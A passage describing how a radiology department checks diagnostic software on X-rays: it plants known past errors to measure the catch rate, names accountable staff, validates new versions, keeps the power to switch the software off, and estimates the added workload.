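The department also plants 20 old X-rays a month, ten with wrong software answers and ten with right ones. The wrong answers are past errors by the software, so they resemble the errors radiologists actually face. Each of these X-rays goes to people who haven't seen it. The planted cases go through both stages, and the program removes them before any report or warning leaves the department. If the final answer is right on 97 of the year's 120 planted errors, the catch rate is 81%, give or take 7 points.

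One named radiologist reads the reports every week and tells each sender what happened. A named engineer at the supplier must find the cause of each serious fault by an agreed date. Before a new version goes live, the radiologist runs it on the stored failures and on a fresh random sample. She has the authority to switch the software off if the error rate rises above a limit the department set in advance.

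The second looks, random checks and planted cases add about 240 readings a month, or 12% more work, whereas having two radiologists read everything would add 100%. These figures are based on invented error rates, so the department should first try the arrangement on a randomly chosen half of its X-rays and compare the final reports with those from its existing practice.
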